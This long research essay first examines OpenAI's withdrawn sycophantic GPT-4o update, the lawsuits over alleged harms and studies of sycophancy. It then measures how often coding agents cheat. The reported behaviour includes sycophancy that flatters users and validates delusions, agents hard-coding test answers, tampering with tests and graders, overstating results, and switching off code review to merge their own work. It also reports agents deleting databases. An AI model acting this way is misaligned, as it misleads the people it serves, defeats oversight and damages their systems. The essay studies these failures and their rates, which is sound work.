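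OpenAI took about another day to remove the update. The update only had to be removed from ChatGPT because, as Neowin reported at launch, OpenAI had not yet released it to outside developers who build products on its models. Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that free users lost the update first.

Sources disagree about which version replaced it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says OpenAI went back to a version from November 2024, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was the one from late March 2025. OpenAI says only that it restored the "previous" version, and its release notes list no GPT-4o update between 27 March and 25 April, so the March version is more likely. On Sunday Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which would include the March one, so removing the April update did not necessarily remove sycophancy from ChatGPT.

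OpenAI responded quickly for a company whose product had about 500 million weekly users. Customers complained, the press covered the problem, and staff acted without waiting for a regulator or a court. This supports Wentworth's expectation that ordinary business will deal with problems people can see.

But OpenAI had also produced the fault, and chosen the faulty version over the alternatives, in the ordinary course of business. Public use revealed what the trial had missed because it gave OpenAI a different kind of evidence. The trial measured ratings and how often people came back, while the public posted ChatGPT's whole replies for others to read. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update, which is consistent with the average user still liking it.

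That kind of detection also depended on how blatant the flattery was. María Victoria Carro, who directs research at an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN that all current models are sycophantic to some degree, and that sycophancy reduces trust if it is too obvious. A slightly less flattering model might have kept its good ratings without prompting the screenshots, and nothing in OpenAI's launch process that April would reliably have caught it.

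### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In the two posts, OpenAI promised changes to its training, tests and announcements. Public documents show that it carried out several of them, but others are harder to check from outside.

| Promise | Evidence up to August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Train models against sycophancy | Done for GPT-5, released in August 2025 |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Done for GPT-5 |
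| Improve user trials | Early GPT-5 trials measured sycophancy in real replies |
| Test for problems beyond sycophancy | New tests in October 2025, including one for emotional reliance |
| Offer a choice of personalities | Done by late 2025 |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | Partly done |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test phase in some cases | No mention in the release notes |
| Treat faults in behaviour as grounds to block a launch | Not visible in the release notes |
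| Give more weight to testers' impressions | Not visible in the release notes |

The best evidence comes from GPT-5, for which OpenAI added the sycophancy test that was missing in April. It scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This directly answers Shear, because OpenAI still used trials but now measured sycophancy as well as approval.

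OpenAI produced these figures itself, and they compare GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o rather than with the withdrawn version. Using a score in training also makes it a weaker test of the trained model. If the same kind of scoring produced both the reward and the results, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery that the scoring detects and kept some that the scoring misses. The system card doesn't describe the scoring in enough detail to rule this out.

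OpenAI published the new tests of October 2025 in an addendum after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The tests matter because a model can encourage emotional dependence without obvious flattery, so a test for sycophancy alone could miss it.

OpenAI has been less consistent about announcements. Two of its release notes from June 2025, for a voice update and a new reasoning model, include sections on limitations. By early 2026 it was announcing even small adjustments to tone, but its February and March entries on updates to its default chat models describe only improvements. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced the time a model could spend thinking when used on one setting, and the only mention of this in its release notes is in an entry from 4 February.

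The promise to block launches is the hardest to assess because release notes don't list what a company held back. They do record another withdrawal, in June 2025, when OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI again found the problem after release, but this time through automated monitoring, which detected a rise in content flags, rather than through screenshots posted by users. Whether such monitoring would have caught the April update depends on what it flags, since a reply can be flattering and harmful without breaking OpenAI's content rules.

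## Did withdrawing the update end the harm?

OpenAI's rollback removed the April update, but GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another nine and a half months, until 13 February 2026. Its sycophancy score in August 2025 showed that the fault remained in a milder form. Families and state governments have since sued OpenAI over deaths, delusions and suicide attempts that they blame on ChatGPT. Most of their claims concern GPT-4o or ChatGPT in general rather than the version OpenAI withdrew. As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether any of the claims is true.

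### Why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got the model back. Some users had grown attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

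When OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o, it gave two reasons for having restored it earlier. Some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to the new model, especially creative brainstorming, and they had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". They may have wanted warmth without flattery, since a doctor can be warm while giving bad news. But a warm model and one that agrees too readily can feel much the same to the user.

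OpenAI said it could now retire GPT-4o because it had improved the personality of newer models and let users adjust how warm those models were, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 900 million weekly users, about 900,000 people a day were still choosing the model. The number would be lower if the company counted only people who used ChatGPT that day. Only some users could choose GPT-4o, so its share among them was higher than 0.1%. If one user in twenty had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of that group.

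The people who kept using GPT-4o were presumably those who liked it most. If some of them liked it because they were lonely or unwell, the remaining users may have been at greater risk than the average user, but OpenAI has published nothing that would settle this. The retirement also applied only to ChatGPT. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI said the model would remain available through its API, which lets other companies build products on its models.

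### What the plaintiffs allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

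OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's answer, which blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. It also pointed to his history of depression, according to Shafaq News' *Chatbot suicide suit*. The family's lawyer replies that OpenAI is blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

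In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Four concern suicides. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an article on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists the ages of those who died as 17, 23, 26 and 48. The other three plaintiffs allege psychological harm. The lawyers say people began by using ChatGPT for tasks such as schoolwork and recipes, and that it gradually became a manipulative confidant. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people towards help.

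Two further suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued in a California state court and his estate in a federal court. Both estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, and his estate alleges that it supported his belief that his mother was spying on him.

The states' claims are broader. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users and encouraged dependence. A state could in principle win by proving that OpenAI misled consumers, without proving that ChatGPT caused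 a particular death. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and wanted policies for the whole industry rather than for one company (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death that February. They allege that GPT-4o helped her stop taking her medication without her doctors' knowledge. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that newer models are better at recognizing urgent situations, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

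The dates of the deaths matter because the withdrawn update was in use for only about five days in late April 2025.

| Person | Date of death | State of GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 11 April 2025 | Two weeks before the withdrawn update |
| Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg | August 2025 | More than three months after the rollback |
| Austin Gordon | November 2025 | Available to paying users |
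| Bowen Wan | 12 February 2026 | One day before its retirement |
| Mathias Habib | 22 April 2026 | More than two months after its retirement |

The update can't have contributed to Adam Raine's death, because OpenAI hadn't released it yet. It could have contributed to the later cases if the people involved used ChatGPT during those five days, but it can't account for months of conversations afterwards.

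Gordon's mother alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her 40-year-old son's suicide. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports that his last exchange with ChatGPT took place in late October 2025, six months after the rollback. The parents of Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say that ChatGPT drew him from Stoic philosophy into nihilism. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegation that on 30 March 2026 he asked it directly about ending his life. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT by then, so if the parents' account is right, the danger wasn't confined to that model.

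Some of the other lawsuits have little to do with sycophancy. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose in 2025, allege that ChatGPT wrongly told him he could safely combine certain drugs. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT failed to recognize the threat in the accused gunman's messages. A model could make either mistake without being sycophantic, so these cases are poor evidence about whether harm from the April fault continued after OpenAI withdrew the update.

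### Where the cases stand

A California court ordered the coordination of twelve cases in February 2026. One judge in San Francisco now handles them together before any trial, and the Wan case has joined them. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, describes the coordinated cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o. Coordination means that the cases share enough questions to be handled together, not that either side is right.

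In April 2026, a federal judge allowed the case over Soelberg's death to proceed, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it was too similar to the state case over his mother's death. He did so partly because ChatGPT's role in his mother's killing and its role in Soelberg's suicide are separate questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He didn't rule on either.

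OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suits over the university shooting, saying that established law doesn't recognize the claims (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). As of 1 December 2026, the families in San Francisco still didn't know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

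Courts may spend a long time on questions other than whether ChatGPT caused harm. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists several. One is whether ChatGPT is a product, since American product liability law doesn't cover services and OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service. Judges must also decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, whether a law that shields websites from liability for other people's posts applies, and what counts as a design defect in a language model. OpenAI could win on any of these grounds even if ChatGPT did contribute to a death. Neither a dismissal nor a settlement would show whether the product was safe.

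### How much can a single case show?

Wan's case has more evidence than most. Before job interviews, she worried that lamotrigine, her anti-seizure drug, was affecting her speech. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule reducing her dose to zero over about 25 days, told her not to mention it to a doctor, and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have exposed the plan. Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* reports that the New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages and found that Wan expressed worry at least 158 times. Once, ChatGPT told her she had absolutely no reason to be concerned.

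To show that sycophancy killed her, her parents would need to establish three things. The first is that she stopped taking the drug because of ChatGPT. The messages can show what ChatGPT advised and whether she followed the advice, but not what she would have done otherwise, and she already had her own reason to want a lower dose.

They must then show that stopping the drug caused her death. According to the complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her blood contained about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level of the drug. That fits the parents' account, because stopping such drugs can make seizures more likely. But people with epilepsy sometimes die this way while taking their medication, and Wan still had a few seizures a month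 when she was taking hers. No court has established the link, according to Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice*.

Lastly, the advice would have to be bad because it was tailored to please her, rather than because the model lacked medical knowledge. The alleged praise and reassurance suggest sycophancy. One test would be to give the same model the same medical facts from a user who wanted to stay on the drug. If the model advised that user to stay on it, its advice would depend on what the user wanted.

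In other cases, the chatbot's effect is harder to isolate because the person was already ill or in difficulty. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) covers a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Soelberg had struggled with alcohol abuse. An earlier illness is another possible explanation for what happened, but it may also be why the chatbot's agreement was so dangerous. A delusional person who is told that the conspiracy is real may come to harm, while a healthy person would dismiss the claim. The question is whether the same person, with the same illness, would have been safer if the model had answered differently.

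Even if every allegation were true, we couldn't tell from the lawsuits how often such harm happens. Lawyers bring cases where someone has come to harm and left a record of the conversations, while people whose chatbot persuaded them to call a doctor have no reason to sue. The suits are useful for identifying kinds of harm to look for, but estimating a rate also requires data on people who didn't sue.

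### Harm too small to see in any one case

Suppose 900 million people use a chatbot, and that without it they would die by suicide at a rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly the world average. About 81,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have used it in their last weeks, and some would have discussed their plans with it. We would therefore expect to find a few dozen tragic conversations whether the chatbot is harmful, harmless or somewhat helpful.

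Now suppose that the chatbot multiplies every user's risk by *R*. In the simplest case:

*share of users' deaths caused by the chatbot = (R − 1) / R*

If *R* is 1.01, the chatbot causes about 810 extra deaths a year, but these are only about 1% of the deaths among its users. Without more specific evidence, a family that sued would have about a 1% chance of being right that the chatbot caused the death. That chance would exceed 50% only if *R* were greater than 2. A chatbot could therefore cause 810 deaths a year while almost every individual case against it remained unconvincing, and it could prevent as many without getting credit.

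These numbers are invented, apart from the rough suicide rate, and a real chatbot would affect some people far more than others. Messages like Wan's can also make an individual case much stronger than we would expect from the average. But the example shows why we can't infer much about the total harm from either a large number of lawsuits or the lack of a verdict.

OpenAI, which has better data than anyone else, estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations that include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Hindustan Times reports that NPR calculated this would be more than 1.35 million people a week if there are 900 million users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 630,000 people given the same number of users.

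These are estimates of how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, and they would be large even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free, private and available at any hour. Without a comparable figure for similar people who don't use ChatGPT, the percentages can't show that using it makes anyone worse.

These estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. If the true share of users with suicidal plans were 0.10%, and OpenAI's method caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 other users, it would report 0.15%. A third of the people it counted would have no such plans. In practice, the method would also miss anyone who hid their intentions, so the true number could be higher or lower than the estimate.

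OpenAI could use its own data to learn more about whether GPT-4o caused harm. In August 2025, it moved free users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without asking them, so the change didn't depend on how each person felt. If signs of crisis fell more among these users over the following months than in a comparable group whose model stayed the same, that would be evidence that GPT-4o had been making things worse. Comparing people who chose GPT-4o with people who chose GPT-5 would be much less informative, because people who seek out a comforting model may already differ from those who don't.

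### What experiments have found

Experiments avoid the problem of people choosing their own model, because researchers decide what each participant sees. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did. It also reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one.

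Participants who got sycophantic advice were less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced they had been right. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. The effect appeared across a broad population, which suggests sycophancy can influence people who aren't especially vulnerable or new to the technology.

One possible explanation is that the sycophantic model's replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. For example, a user who asks for advice after a row with a sister might hear a lot about setting boundaries and nothing about why the sister was upset. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so the explanation still needs to be tested.

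This is the best evidence that sycophancy changes what people think and intend to do, but the harm it measures is small. Participants reported their intentions soon after reading or receiving the advice, and people don't always do what they say they will. Being less willing to apologize is also much less serious than developing a delusion or attempting suicide. Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people to a model that encourages suicide, so experiments will probably continue to provide better evidence about mild harms than about the harms in the lawsuits.

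The participants' ratings help explain why some users wanted GPT-4o back. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of the model in April 2025 because of user complaints, and further complaints led it to restore a milder version in August.

### A fault that shows in days and harm that takes months

People could recognize the April update's flattery from a single screenshot. Milder flattery is harder to recognize because each reply may look like ordinary kindness. Whether a reply does harm depends on who is reading it and on the replies they received over the previous weeks.

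Another problem is that ChatGPT's safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, as OpenAI has acknowledged. A tester who sends one message about suicide may therefore get a careful answer, while someone who has been talking to the model for hours gets a worse one. Testers can find this problem in an afternoon, but only if they test long conversations.

Milder sycophancy is still a fast-feedback failure, because OpenAI could measure it in GPT-4o's replies at any time. Learning how those replies affect people takes longer. The Raines sued four months after OpenAI withdrew the April update, over a death that happened before its release, and OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis two months after the lawsuit. A developer that waits for evidence of serious harm before treating mild sycophancy as urgent will get that evidence late, and it may never be conclusive.

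The milder fault also lasted much longer. After the rollback, GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for about 100 days, while the withdrawn update had been the default for about five. If daily use was equal, the restored version did more total harm if its average conversation did more than a twentieth as much harm as one with the withdrawn update. Nobody has measured the harm per conversation for either version, so it isn't known which did more harm.

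## How often do coding agents cheat in real use, and what does it cost?

In public logs of real coding sessions, agents seriously overstate their success about 2% of the time and seriously weaken the checks on their work about as often. Most misbehaviour wastes developers' time and tries their patience, and lasting damage is rare. Rates can be far higher on tests that make cheating easy or tempting, reaching 80% of attempts in some cases.

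### How an agent passes a test without doing the task

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to write a function that calculates the cost of shipping a parcel. The first kilogram costs £3 and each further kilogram costs £2. The shop supplies three tests: a 1 kg parcel should cost £3, a 2 kg parcel £5 and a 5 kg parcel £11. An honest solution needs one line of arithmetic, but the agent writes this:

```python
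def shipping_cost(weight):
    if weight == 1: return 3
    if weight == 2: return 5
    if weight == 5: return 11
    return 0
```

All three tests pass, and the agent reports that the function works, but the next customer with a 3 kg parcel pays nothing instead of £7. The agent could also have made the tests pass by rewriting them to expect whatever its code returned, or by altering the program that runs them. Rogero quotes a note that an OpenAI model wrote to itself during training: "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

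Reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests strengthens this habit because honest and dishonest solutions that pass earn the same reward. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model's honest attempts at a hard task pass 20% of the time, its cheating attempts pass 90% of the time, and it starts by cheating in 10% of attempts. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its average reward, the share of cheating attempts rises to 33% after one round, 69% after two and 91% after three. Real training shifts the share in the same direction, but in smaller steps.

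A grader that caught half the cheats would not stop this, since cheating would still pass 45% of the time. On an easy task, where honest attempts pass 95% of the time, the same rule makes cheating slightly less common. So training encourages cheating mainly on tasks the model can't yet do properly.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Rogero cites results from the Qwen Team, which develops coding models, and an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on what o3 does when human instructions conflict with what the grading algorithm rewards. As training went on, o3 increasingly favoured what the grader rewards. An agent working for a customer isn't scored this way, but it may keep the habits it learned in training.

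### What agents do in real sessions

Transluce, an AI research organisation, made the most direct measurement in an August 2026 study of 8,600 real sessions. Some came from its own use of coding agents and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to share. Rogero cites the study to show that cheating isn't limited to tests.

Transluce wrote detailed rubrics for two behaviours, overselling and evading monitoring. An agent oversells if its messages alone would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete, or better checked, than the agent's own records show. This counts only if the agent could easily have given an accurate report. An agent evades monitoring if it weakens a check on its work without the user's informed permission, for example by deleting a failing test.

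A case counted as severe if it had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to production, or if the behaviour was flagrant. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

Some of the flagrant cases did little damage. In one, an agent was supposed to interview its user about a design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a decision for each question and saved the decisions in a file, where other agents would treat them as settled. The user noticed, and the agent's work was undone. In a more consequential case, an agent found that a project required someone to review changes before they entered the main version of the code. It switched off the requirement, merged its own work and switched the requirement back on.

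The language model Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol then made the strongest case against each severe verdict and could overturn it, while Transluce's staff checked samples and disagreements by hand. This procedure is better at avoiding false accusations than at avoiding missed cases, because Transluce told the judge to treat unclear cases as not severe and found that agents' omissions were harder to detect than their false statements.

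The figure for monitor evasion also depends on one user, who accounted for almost half of the severe cases. Without that user, the rate would be about 1%, unless they also supplied a large share of the sessions. Transluce suggests that this user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. An agent can evade a review only if the project requires one, so a low rate may just mean that a project has few checks.

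Transluce warns against using its results to rank models, because each model's results come from a different, non-random set of sessions. If developers gave the best model their strictest projects, that model would have more rules to break and could look worse than a weaker one.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for something broader than cheating. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for breakdowns that led the developer to correct the agent or object. They found 16,118 episodes, with these outcomes:

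| Outcome | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| No damage | 0.08% |
| Lost effort or trust only | 90.50% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% |
| Impossible to tell from the log | 0.91% |

Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. For example, agents published a release without confirmation or deleted work the developer hadn't saved to the project's history. The number is uncertain because the model's judgement of severity matched the human reference labels in only 64% of a sample. The method also misses anything the developer didn't notice or mention, including well-hidden cheats.

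About 23% of the episodes involved an agent misreporting its own work, or roughly one for every six sessions. This is far more than Transluce's 1.8% because Tang and colleagues also counted minor and honest errors, such as an agent saying that a button works when the developer immediately finds that it doesn't. The two studies aren't independent, since 5,785 of the 20,574 sessions also came from SWE-chat.

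Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per user message fell, as Wentworth would expect, since breakdowns annoy paying customers. But a growing share of them were cases where agents disobeyed instructions or inaccurately reported their own work. Misreporting may still have become less common overall, because there were fewer breakdowns per message. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obedience or honesty, which are harder to measure.

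### Why thousands of reports give no rate

A much larger number comes from a public database called Reward Hacking in the Wild. According to Vaughan's *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration*, the database held 3,607 reports that users had posted on GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X between January 2025 and June 2026. Its compilers write in *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad* that the examples range from minor inconveniences to losses of thousands of dollars. A language model sorted the reports by type and severity, but nobody verified that every report was genuine.

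By that classification, 40.7% of the incidents were negligible, 38.1% were minor, 17.1% were costly to recover from, and 3.4% (about 120 incidents) caused severe or irreversible harm. As with the lawsuits against OpenAI, we can't turn these reports into a rate because, as Vaughan points out, nobody knows how many sessions took place.

We also can't infer from the 3.4% what share of all incidents are severe, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than an unwanted comment in their code. As a hypothetical example, suppose that agents caused a million incidents, of which 1,000 were severe, and that people reported 12% of the severe ones and 0.35% of the others. This would produce almost the same database as the actual one, with about 3,600 reports, 3.3% of them severe, even though only 0.1% of all incidents were severe.

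Other collections have the same limitation. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that documented nearly 700 cases of chatbots and agents ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving people. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) started with 16,586 GitHub issues and confirmed only 547 as safety issues after removing ordinary bugs, setup errors and feature requests. So a raw count of complaints can be far too high as well as too low.

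*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents, 67 of them with coding agents. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. This may be because agents became more dangerous, or because people used them more and reported problems more often. Among the 72 incidents classed as "in the wild", data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases.

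### How often agents cheat when researchers tempt them

In a controlled test, researchers choose the task and know how many attempts the agent made, so they can calculate a rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 on how the wording of a request affects cheating. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
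| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| "Please do not reward hack" | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests small samples, so the differences between prompts could be chance. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. In its May 2026 risk report, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. According to Rogero, the model tried elaborate ways of stealing the grading rubric from the testing software.

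Several benchmarks measure cheating more systematically. EvilGenie gives agents programming problems that they can pass by hard-coding the expected answers or tampering with the tests, and Rogero cites it as evidence that current agents do this. The Reward Hacking Benchmark, by Kunvar Thaman, tests tool-using agents. In 72% of the episodes where an agent cheated, its written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Thaman found that models trained with reinforcement learning tended to cheat more.

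These studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often:

| Study | How it detects cheating | More capable models |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | The tests contradict the instructions, so passing requires cheating | Generally cheat more, except among Claude models |
| Audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool | A model reviews how agents reached their solutions | Generally cheat more, except among GPT models |
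| SpecBench | Agents pass more of the visible tests than of the hidden ones | Cheat less |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Agents use exploits on standard and harder tasks | No simple pattern, but models that behave on standard tasks may cheat on harder ones |

Part of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of the tasks. An agent has most reason to cheat when it can't succeed honestly, and it must also find a way to cheat and then use it:

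*chance of cheating = chance the honest attempt fails × chance of finding a shortcut × chance of taking it*

A more capable model fails less often but finds more shortcuts. Suppose a weak model finds a shortcut 20% of the time, a strong model finds one 80% of the time, and each takes half of the shortcuts it finds. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Task | Weak model fails honestly | Weak model cheats | Strong model fails honestly | Strong model cheats |
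|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Hard | 95% | 9.5% | 60% | 24% |
| Impossible | 100% | 10% | 100% | 40% |

The strong model cheats less on easy tasks and more on hard ones, although both models are equally willing to cheat. This would explain why capable models generally look worse on ImpossibleBench, where honest success is impossible. It doesn't explain the exceptions for Claude and GPT models, which may reflect differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI trained them.

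The studies also measure different things. SpecBench compares an agent's results on tests it can see with its results on hidden tests. A large gap may mean that the agent wrote code to fit the visible tests, but an honest agent that overlooked an unusual case would also do worse on the hidden ones. More skilled agents make fewer such mistakes, so the gap could shrink even if they are just as likely to cheat.

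In Cursor's audit, a model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a standard coding benchmark and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution rather than working it out. Retrieving solutions invalidates a benchmark score, but in real use, a developer who wanted a bug fixed would often be glad if the agent looked up an existing fix.

Researchers choose test tasks that give an agent a reason and an opportunity to cheat, while much everyday programming is easy enough to do properly, so these percentages can't be used as estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The tests show what agents tend to do when they get stuck, which will matter more if customers give them harder work.

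### Cheating, over-eagerness and mistakes

Many of the worst reported losses don't involve cheating. An agent cheats when it makes its work look better than it is, as with the hard-coded shipping costs. An over-eager agent might write the function correctly but then change the prices on the shop's live website without asking. An agent that misreads the price list and charges £2 for the first kilogram has made a mistake.

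These problems need different remedies. Hidden tests can expose the hard-coded function, but they won't stop an agent from changing the live website. Preventing that requires limits on what the agent can access. A company also needs review and backups to protect against mistakes.

*Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad* groups over-eagerness with reward hacking. On this view, training rewarded agents more for finishing tasks than for respecting limits, so they finish the task even when a safeguard is in the way. That is plausible, but a report that an agent exceeded its instructions doesn't show why it did so. Over-eagerness and reward hacking can also be hard to tell apart. Transluce found that agents in severe cases of monitor evasion often reasoned that skipping a check was "pragmatic" because the change was small.

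In the database of 3,607 reports, over-eagerness is far more common than cheating in the narrow sense. Vaughan lists over-eagerness in 43.4% of reports, destructive actions in 17.2%, reward hacking in 6.0% and test tampering in 1.2% (a report can have more than one label). These figures probably understate cheating, because users notice a missing folder more easily than a weakened test.

Carelessness is common in controlled tests too. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), the most common fault was acting without reading the necessary files, or after misreading them. Agents did this in 22% to 33% of code-writing cases and in up to 98.5% of cases where they operated a computer system. On coding tasks, they also made unintended changes to the code in up to 59% of cases. Agents often appeared to complete the task anyway, so a test of the final result wouldn't reveal the fault. The same model could behave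 very differently depending on the software that connected it to its tools, so developers may be able to reduce some of these faults without retraining.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 on agentic coding tasks, though at low absolute rates. OpenAI also tested whether the models could finish a task without overwriting a user's changes and data. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but equally well when the score also required completing the task. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them.

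The best-known kind of loss is a deleted database. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so its account of the cause needs some caution. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage and lost significant data, which disrupted its customers' businesses.

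If that account is right, the agent made a mistake and had nothing to gain from the deletion. The failure was obvious almost at once, but nobody could have intervened in nine seconds. Backups normally make a deletion reversible, but here the agent was able to delete those too.

An incident at Meta did less lasting harm. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents compiled by the software vendor Oso, says that an employee acted on an agent's advice and set off a chain of events that exposed sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that nobody had mishandled user data. Oso sells protection against such incidents and so has a reason to stress them, but it did include Meta's statement.

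### When cheap errors add up

A typical incident does little damage because a developer notices it and tells the agent to fix it. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution needed an explicit objection from the developer, and agents corrected themselves in only 3%. The low rate of damage therefore depends partly on how closely developers were watching.

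Developers may watch agents less closely as they delegate more to them. Tang and colleagues compared agents built into a code editor, where developers usually follow each step, with agents that run from the command line and often take on broader tasks. When agents damaged a system, the damage affected something outside the project, such as a live service, in 7.8% of episodes for command-line agents and 1.6% for editor agents. The developers, agents and tasks also differed between the two groups, so the comparison doesn't show that looser supervision caused the difference.

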